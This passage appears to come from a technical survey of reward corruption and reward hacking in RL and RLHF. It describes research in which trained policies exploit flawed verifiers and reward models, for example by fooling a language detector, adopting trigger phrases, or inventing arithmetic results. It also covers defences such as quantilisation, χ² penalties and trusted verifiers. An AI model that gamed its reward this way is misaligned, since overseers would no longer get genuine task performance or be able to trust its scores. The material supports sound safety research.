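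In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the learner can find all the true rewards, and its regret per step goes to zero, when it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q observing states, the majority is right. This is the same one-half barrier as in robust estimation. The majority vote works here because each observing state gets one vote, however often the learner visits it. If a robot spends 99% of its time in the shower, 99% of its readings come from there, but they count as a single vote. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state is observed only from itself, so a majority vote works only if no state is corrupt.

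The theorem gives only a weak guarantee about learning speed. Its proof uses a learner that moves at random, and for the 25-square grid the bound on the learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A learner that planned its visits would need far fewer. The paper's experiments do not test decoupled feedback.

The assumption about where errors come from suits broken sensors better than bad judgement. If a person overrates tidy-looking rooms, the robot will get the same wrong answer wherever it asks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

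*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to actions. At each step the policy samples two actions independently. It carries out one, a supervisor rates the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose working deserves a rating of 1, while pressing a certain button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action that the policy carries out, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10. With decoupled ratings, if the policy presses the button with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p for working and 10p for pressing, so working stays ahead by 1 whatever the value of p.

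Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average policy gradient update if it adds the same amount to every rating. They also trained neural networks in a simulated 3D environment, where standard algorithms learned to tamper and the decoupled ones did not. The method needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of an action. Its guarantee doesn't cover a verifier that accepts any response in one odd format, because that error depends on the response being rated.

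### Rewards that don't fit their surroundings

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, look for false rewards without any extra feedback. They assume that similar states have similar true rewards:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where d is a distance between states that the designer supplies. Corruption is "spiky" if the corrupt states break this rule more badly than sound states do. One measure is the number of other states with which a state's observed reward conflicts. The algorithm ranks the states by this number, removes them from the top, and stops when no conflicts remain. Mancuso and colleagues prove that it removes exactly the corrupt states. The learner then replaces each removed reward with the lowest value that the remaining ones allow.

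They tested it on a small grid where the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 along the two far edges. Two corners with a true reward of 6 show a reward of 11. Each of these false corners conflicts with eight other squares, while no correctly labeled square conflicts with more than two. A standard learner went to a false corner and averaged a true reward of 48. With the correction it averaged 64, the best possible, but needed nearly twice as many episodes as a learner trained on the true rewards.

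The assumption of smooth rewards would be hard to satisfy for mathematics or code, where changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A genuine solution can therefore also look like a spike in reward among similar failures. And if a verifier wrongly accepts a whole family of similar responses, their rewards produce few conflicts.

### How 0.05% of the labels spoiled a text generator

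In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to complete Sudoku grids. Their reward model learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of the dataset) were actually invalid. All 500 ended in the same digit, and no other grid did.

The reward model was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, but when the researchers tested it on 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, it accepted all of them. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs with the ending rose to about 85%. The average reward passed 0.8, although fewer than 15% of the outputs were valid. A network that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including those labelled wrongly, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

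The errors were a tiny share of the dataset but all of the evidence about grids with that ending. An adversary could exploit the same weakness by corrupting every rating of a chatbot's medical answers. No adversary was needed here, because training led the policy to the grids where the feedback was wrong.

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors even when the training labels are correct. In another experiment, every grid in the reward model's training data ended in the same digit. The reward model accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 in 1,000 with other endings. Fewer than 10% of the trained generator's outputs were valid. In a real translation task, experts had marked nearly every use of one punctuation mark as free of errors. After training, more than three-quarters of the translations contained that mark, despite a KL penalty.

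### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors to a perfect verifier for decimal arithmetic problems and trained two language models with a close variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to new problems.

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
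| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a certain harmless word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a word tied to a bad habit | 0.6 | 2.0 |

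Random errors mostly delayed learning, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo was still well behind at the end of training. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, learning plateaued. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every response, so the responses in a group all had the same reward and the models had almost nothing left to learn from.

The two words had very different effects because the models also learned the kind of answer each word appeared in. The harmless word appeared at the start of otherwise normal reasoning. The other word came with a style of answering that replaced the arithmetic with an invented result, so rewarding the word reinforced the whole style.

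To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 short phrases. For each, they measured how often the untrained model used it and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the phrase. A negative value means that those responses are worse than the rest of their group. Here are four of the runs:

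| Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while rare ones died out as the model learned to answer correctly. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread and cause a plateau, even if they started out rare.

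A rough calculation shows why the starting frequency matters. The verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer and to a wrong one that contains the phrase. If training multiplied the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, their relative shares would never change. Suppose that 20% of the responses without the phrase are initially correct. A phrase with a starting frequency of 5.9% would end up in 24% of responses, and one with a starting frequency of 12.8% in 42%. The real outcomes were more extreme, probably because reinforcing one response also makes similar responses more likely.

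The overall error rate gives little warning of a collapse. When the phrase that caused the collapse appeared in 12.8% of responses, the false-positive rate was about 13% and J was about 0.87. If the errors had been random, theory would predict only slightly slower learning. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept approximate answers only if they erred in one direction. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo.

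A policy can also learn to avoid the verifier's errors. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. Because training favours whatever the verifier accepts, the share of corrupted rewards can fall from almost 100% as well as rise from 1%.

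Unreliable triggers did less harm. When the harmful word worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A correct answer always earns 1, so a model that can learn to solve the problem earns more by doing so than by giving wrong answers that pass half the time.

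The arithmetic was simple and the researchers planted the errors themselves, but similar failures occur with ordinary verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, weak unit tests inflated the training reward, but the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. A flawed verifier may do little damage if the policy rarely produces the responses that exploit it.

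### Checking with a trusted verifier

Some training steps can use a slower but more reliable verifier, which corresponds to the safe state in Everitt and colleagues' theory. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating the flawed verifier with the perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. The harmful word still caused a collapse, but more slowly, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. On average, these schedules resemble a trigger that works 90% or 50% of the time, so the results fit those for unreliable triggers.

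In most runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so its rewards gave them nothing to learn from, and the improvement came from the trusted steps. If a designer later stopped the trusted checks, the remaining verifier could no longer tell good responses from bad ones. In real applications, the trusted verifier would be a person or a more expensive model, which can also make mistakes.

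### Repairing the tests or retraining the verifier

Repairing tests can take little work or money when the designer knows which ones are weak. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that needed only 16 sampled programs per task to predict where weak unit tests would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives. Another project repaired nine of eleven exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. A third revised the graders for tool-using agents and cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%.

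Gupta and Joshi count seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, and none of these three projects is among them. One of the seven replaced a faulty checker for logic puzzles. The original checked only the predicted labels, so models learned to list labels instead of finding the underlying rule. With a stricter checker, the observed reward stayed close to the true one throughout training.

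A learned verifier, such as a reward model, can be retrained as the policy changes. Pang and colleagues recommend repeatedly having people judge the policy's latest outputs and updating the reward model with those judgments. This measures the reward model's errors on the outputs the policy now produces, and catches bad outputs that have begun to score well. They report that the approach has succeeded in earlier work but don't test it themselves. It requires money for frequent rounds of annotation, and translation needs bilingual raters.

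In the closest test in the survey, researchers fine-tuned a judge on inputs known to fool it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search found inputs that still fooled them 9–31% of the time. One round of retraining may not be enough, because the policy can move on to errors the designer hasn't found.

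### The missing theory

Each of the seven studies covers a single task or a few models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of theory an even larger gap. For random errors, Rad and colleagues' equation relates a verifier's error rates to the speed of learning under GRPO. Nobody had derived a similar equation for errors that depend on the response and that the policy can learn to trigger.

Gupta and Joshi suggest starting from the theory of corrupt reward decision processes. But its main results assume a finite set of states, all of which the learner can visit, and errors that never change. Everitt and colleagues list both restrictions as open problems, and a language model can produce far too many responses to try them all. The theorems also concern long-run regret, after the learner has explored every state. A theory that predicts what happens in GRPO would have to account for how the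 policy changes during training, since two phrases with almost the same conditional advantage led to final accuracies of 2% and 89%.

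## Does limiting how far the policy moves limit the harm?

The usual protection against an unreliable reward model is a KL penalty of strength β in the RLHF objective. It penalizes the policy for moving away from the base policy π₀, where training starts, in the hope that the policy will rarely produce responses on which the reward model is badly wrong.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that limiting how far the policy moves limits the harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised policies against an imperfect reward model and found that the policies' scores from a stronger model eventually fell. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a small KL divergence does not always prevent this kind of failure.

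### A large reward for a small divergence

The observed reward is the true value plus an error, r = V + X. If the error in the base policy's responses follows a Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, then one response in a million has an error above 1,000. Those responses have an average error of 2,000, while the average error over all responses is 2.

Now take a policy that gives these responses an extra 1% of the probability and makes all the others slightly less likely. The average error rises by 0.01 × (2,000 − 2), or about 20. The KL divergence is

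0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The favoured responses have become 10,000 times as likely, but KL counts only the logarithm of that factor, 9.2, and averages it with the 99% of responses that have hardly changed.

If the error has a unit exponential distribution instead, with P(X > x) = e^(−x), the top millionth lies above 13.8 and averages 14.8. The same change then adds only 0.14. No policy with this KL divergence could add more than 0.46.

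The general argument raises the probability of errors above some threshold t to c/t. Each of these errors is larger than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)).

For the Pareto distribution, this is 2c log(t)/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. For the exponential distribution, it is c for every t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so a policy can gain any amount of observed reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

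Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy has almost the same average true value. The observed reward can therefore grow without limit while the gain in true value shrinks to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result also applies to language models, because a policy can reweight each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward.

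The name makes the result sound worse than it is. In the Pareto example, 99% of the responses are unchanged, so the policy is about as good as before unless the other 1% do serious harm. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true value might rise.

### When the errors have light tails

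Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy for the RLHF objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, which raises the averages of V and X by 1/β each. At β = 1, the average true value rises by 1, with a KL divergence of 1 nat. At β = 0.5, it rises by 2, with a KL divergence of 4 nats. Half of the observed gain is error in both cases, but loosening the penalty still increases the true value.

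Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the true value grows without limit as β shrinks to zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and r has a continuous distribution.

Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that merely average zero at every level of true value are not enough. In a counterexample from the paper, the true value V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. The highest observed rewards then go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors. As selection for higher reward gets stronger, the average true value of the selected responses stays at no more than about 1.

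Dependence may also explain why Gao's policies got worse even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may have features that people dislike.

### How heavy are the tails in practice?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short responses from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify, but were consistent with light tails.

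Random samples provide little information about the far tail, so they also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence was about 2.6 above the chatbot's average, but the chatbot would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very different from the Pareto example.

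The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the reward rather than its error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models still often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a policy to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with token sequences that need not make sense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution. This is weak evidence for catastrophic Goodhart, because the theorem concerns the rewards of the base policy, and a tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy-tailed, as with the exponential distribution.

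Future rewards may be heavy-tailed from the start. An agent rewarded with its profit from trading shares would be one example, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits how much more likely any response can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser ranks the responses of the base policy π₀ by observed reward, keeps the top share q of the probability, and samples from that share in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed form in which a response y has probability π₀(y)/q if it is above the cut-off and 0 if it is below, and responses tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability.

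Let c(y) be the harm that response y does, which is never negative. Since π(y) is at most π₀(y)/q,

Σ π(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(y)c(y).

A quantiliser with q = 1% causes at most 100 times the base policy's expected harm. The proof requires no assumptions about the observed reward, so the bound holds with heavy tails, errors that depend on the true value, and deliberate corruption.

Sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar guarantee. The policy can only choose a response in the sample, so it chooses y with probability at most nπ₀(y). The true value can still fall. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a proof that true performance under such methods often rises at first and then declines.

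The table compares a quantiliser with policies that exploit the far tail. The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's responses, minus 1.

| Policy | KL | χ² | Largest increase in probability | Gain, Pareto error | Gain, exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra 1% on the top millionth | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 times | 20 | 0.14 |
| Extra 0.1% on the top ten-billionth | 0.015 | 10,000 | 10 million times | 200 | 0.02 |
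| Quantiliser, q = 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 100 times | 18 | 4.6 |

By KL, the quantiliser has moved furthest. By the largest increase in probability, it has moved least.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. Suppose again that a verifier wrongly gives its top score to 1% of the base policy's responses. A quantiliser with q = 1% chooses only those responses, while one with q = 10% chooses them a tenth of the time. The designer needs to set q well above the share of exploitable errors, but that share is usually unknown.

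A larger q also means less improvement. If the reward is accurate and normally distributed, the top 10% of responses average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.67. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the benefits of limiting the amount of optimisation are unlikely to outweigh the drawbacks, because such limits restrict an agent's planning everywhere. Quantilising also limits harm less on long tasks, because an agent that quantilises each of 20 successive actions with q = 1/2 can make a sequence of actions about a million times as likely as before.

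Everitt and colleagues use a version of quantilisation in corrupt reward decision processes. Their learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose a share k of the states is corrupt, and for every δ at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a true reward above δ. Then at most about k/(1 − δ) of the states the learner picks from are corrupt. Setting δ = 1 − √k makes this bound √k, so the average true reward is at least (1 − √k)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average true reward is at least 0.94, whereas a learner that maximises observed reward can end up with almost no true reward.

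On the grid with four goal squares and one corrupt square, this learner averaged a true reward of 0.77 out of a possible 0.9 at δ = 0.8, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning. Its results varied widely between runs because a learner that picks the corrupt square stays there. Other kinds of randomness helped much less. For example, a softmax learner, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values, averaged 0.11.

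Everitt and colleagues leave open how a learner could set δ for itself. Without a base policy to sample from, their method would also work poorly for language models, because nonsense answers that the reward model rates highly may far outnumber good ones.

### χ² penalties

A χ² penalty discourages large increases in probability without forbidding them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a χ² divergence of D can raise the average error by at most σ√D, where σ is the error's standard deviation under the base policy. A policy therefore can't exploit heavy-tailed errors without increasing its χ² divergence, provided the errors have finite variance. The Pareto distribution in the example just misses this condition, but one with an exponent of 3 would meet it.

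What does this imply for the true reward? Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the observed and true rewards have a correlation ρ over the base policy's behaviour. Measure both in standard deviations. The true reward is then ρ times the observed one plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the observed reward and has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). If training raises the observed reward by g, the true reward rises by at least

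ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives this version by finding the worst true reward with the given correlation. The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is looser but is positive in the same cases, when g exceeds √(1 − ρ²) × √χ².

At ρ = 0.8, a policy with g = 1 and χ² = 2 gains at least 0.2 in true reward. With the same g and χ² = 9, the true reward could fall by 0.9. The guarantee soon becomes useless as the policy moves further. A KL divergence of 5 nats implies a χ² divergence of at least 147, so the observed reward would have to rise by more than 7 standard deviations to guarantee any gain in true reward. If the policy does something the base policy never does, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

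Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties. In tasks with many steps, they also compared penalties on the choice of action in each state with penalties on the whole distribution of states and actions that the policy visits. The table shows median true rewards over five runs.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
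| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | – |
| χ², states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | – |

Any penalty was far better than none, and the choice between KL and χ² mattered little. The two differed by 0.13 in RLHF, where the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The choice of what to penalize mattered more, at least for glucose control, where slightly smaller insulin doses at each step add up to dangerous glucose levels. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess, though χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

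Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference when they made rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. As penalties, they used Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with KL, but rose and levelled off with orders 2 to 10. However, they used the same β throughout, and a Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

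### What a χ² penalty gives up

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a χ² penalty to DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) in the loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clipping the resulting margin. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined χ² and KL penalty makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under π₀. With KL alone, the factor can reach exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 with the combined penalty and about 485 million with KL alone.

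A simplified version of their example shows the effect. The base policy gives a decent answer half the time, and its true and estimated rewards are both 0.5. One response in 2,000 is of a kind the training comparisons never covered, and the reward model gives it 1 even though it is worthless. The remaining responses are worth 0, and the reward model scores them correctly.

At β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless response 96% of the time, while the best policy under the combined penalty gives it 0.5%. A larger β helps the KL policy, but even at its best setting, near 0.15, its shortfall in true reward relative to always giving the decent answer is about ten times that of the combined-penalty policy at 0.05.

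If the reward model is right and the rare response really is worth 1, the KL policy finds it and earns 0.98, while the other policy still gives it only 0.5% of the time and earns 0.50. As with lone rewards on hard prompts, the observed rewards are the same whether the reward model is right or wrong, so a penalty that protects against rare errors also suppresses rare responses that really are better.

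### Bounded rewards

Huber's estimator limits the influence of each observation, and a designer can limit each reward in the same way before training the policy. In the Pareto example, clipping the errors at 10 reduces the gain from favouring the top millionth from 20 to 0.08.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a smooth limit on the reward. Each response's reward is the average Bradley–Terry probability, σ(r − r_ref), that a rater would prefer it to each of several reference responses to the same prompt. With a single reference, a response that scores 5 above it gets 0.993, and one that scores 50 above it gets almost exactly 1. Raising an already high score therefore adds very little reward.

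Any bound on the reward has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that using a bounded function of the average reward makes the problem worse when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then bring that function close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, so every near-optimal policy has about the same true value as the base policy.

Clipping rewards is harmless when the size of extreme rewards carries no useful information. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But a share-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

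### Several reward models

A designer can also train several reward models and use the median or the minimum of their scores. The median is wrong only if at least half of the models are wrong, and the minimum is too high only if all of the scores are too high.

Suppose each of five reward models overrates 1% of the base policy's responses. If their errors are independent, the median is too high for about one response in 100,000 and the minimum for one in ten billion. But models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share mistakes. If all five overrate the same one in 1,000 responses, so do the median and the minimum. When estimating an average score, the error from these responses is still up to ten times smaller than with a single model. The improvement is much smaller against a policy that maximises the score, because moving entirely onto the overrated responses takes a KL divergence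 of 6.9 nats, compared with 4.6 for a single model.

Shared errors are a concern, as they were for panels of language-model judges. The minimum also penalises a good answer if any one model underrates it. If each of five models independently underrates an unusual but correct answer with probability 20%, the minimum is too low 67% of the time and the median 6%. Both methods take five times as much compute as scoring with one model.

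### Errors that the base policy already makes

All of these limits work best against errors that are rare under the base policy. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the phrase that caused a collapse appeared in 12.8% of responses before training. Using that phrase every time requires a KL divergence of only 2.1 nats and a χ² divergence of 6.8, and increases the probability of each response containing it by a factor of less than eight. A quantiliser with q = 10% could choose only responses that contain the phrase. Clipping would have changed nothing, because the verifier's rewards were already 0 or 1, and a bounded reward can still be wrong for every response that the policy gives.

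A much tighter limit would contain the damage. If no response could become more than twice as likely, the phrase could appear in at most 26% of responses. But the same limit would apply to correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B started at 20.6% correct, so it could not have exceeded 41.2%, less than half the accuracy it reached with a perfect verifier.
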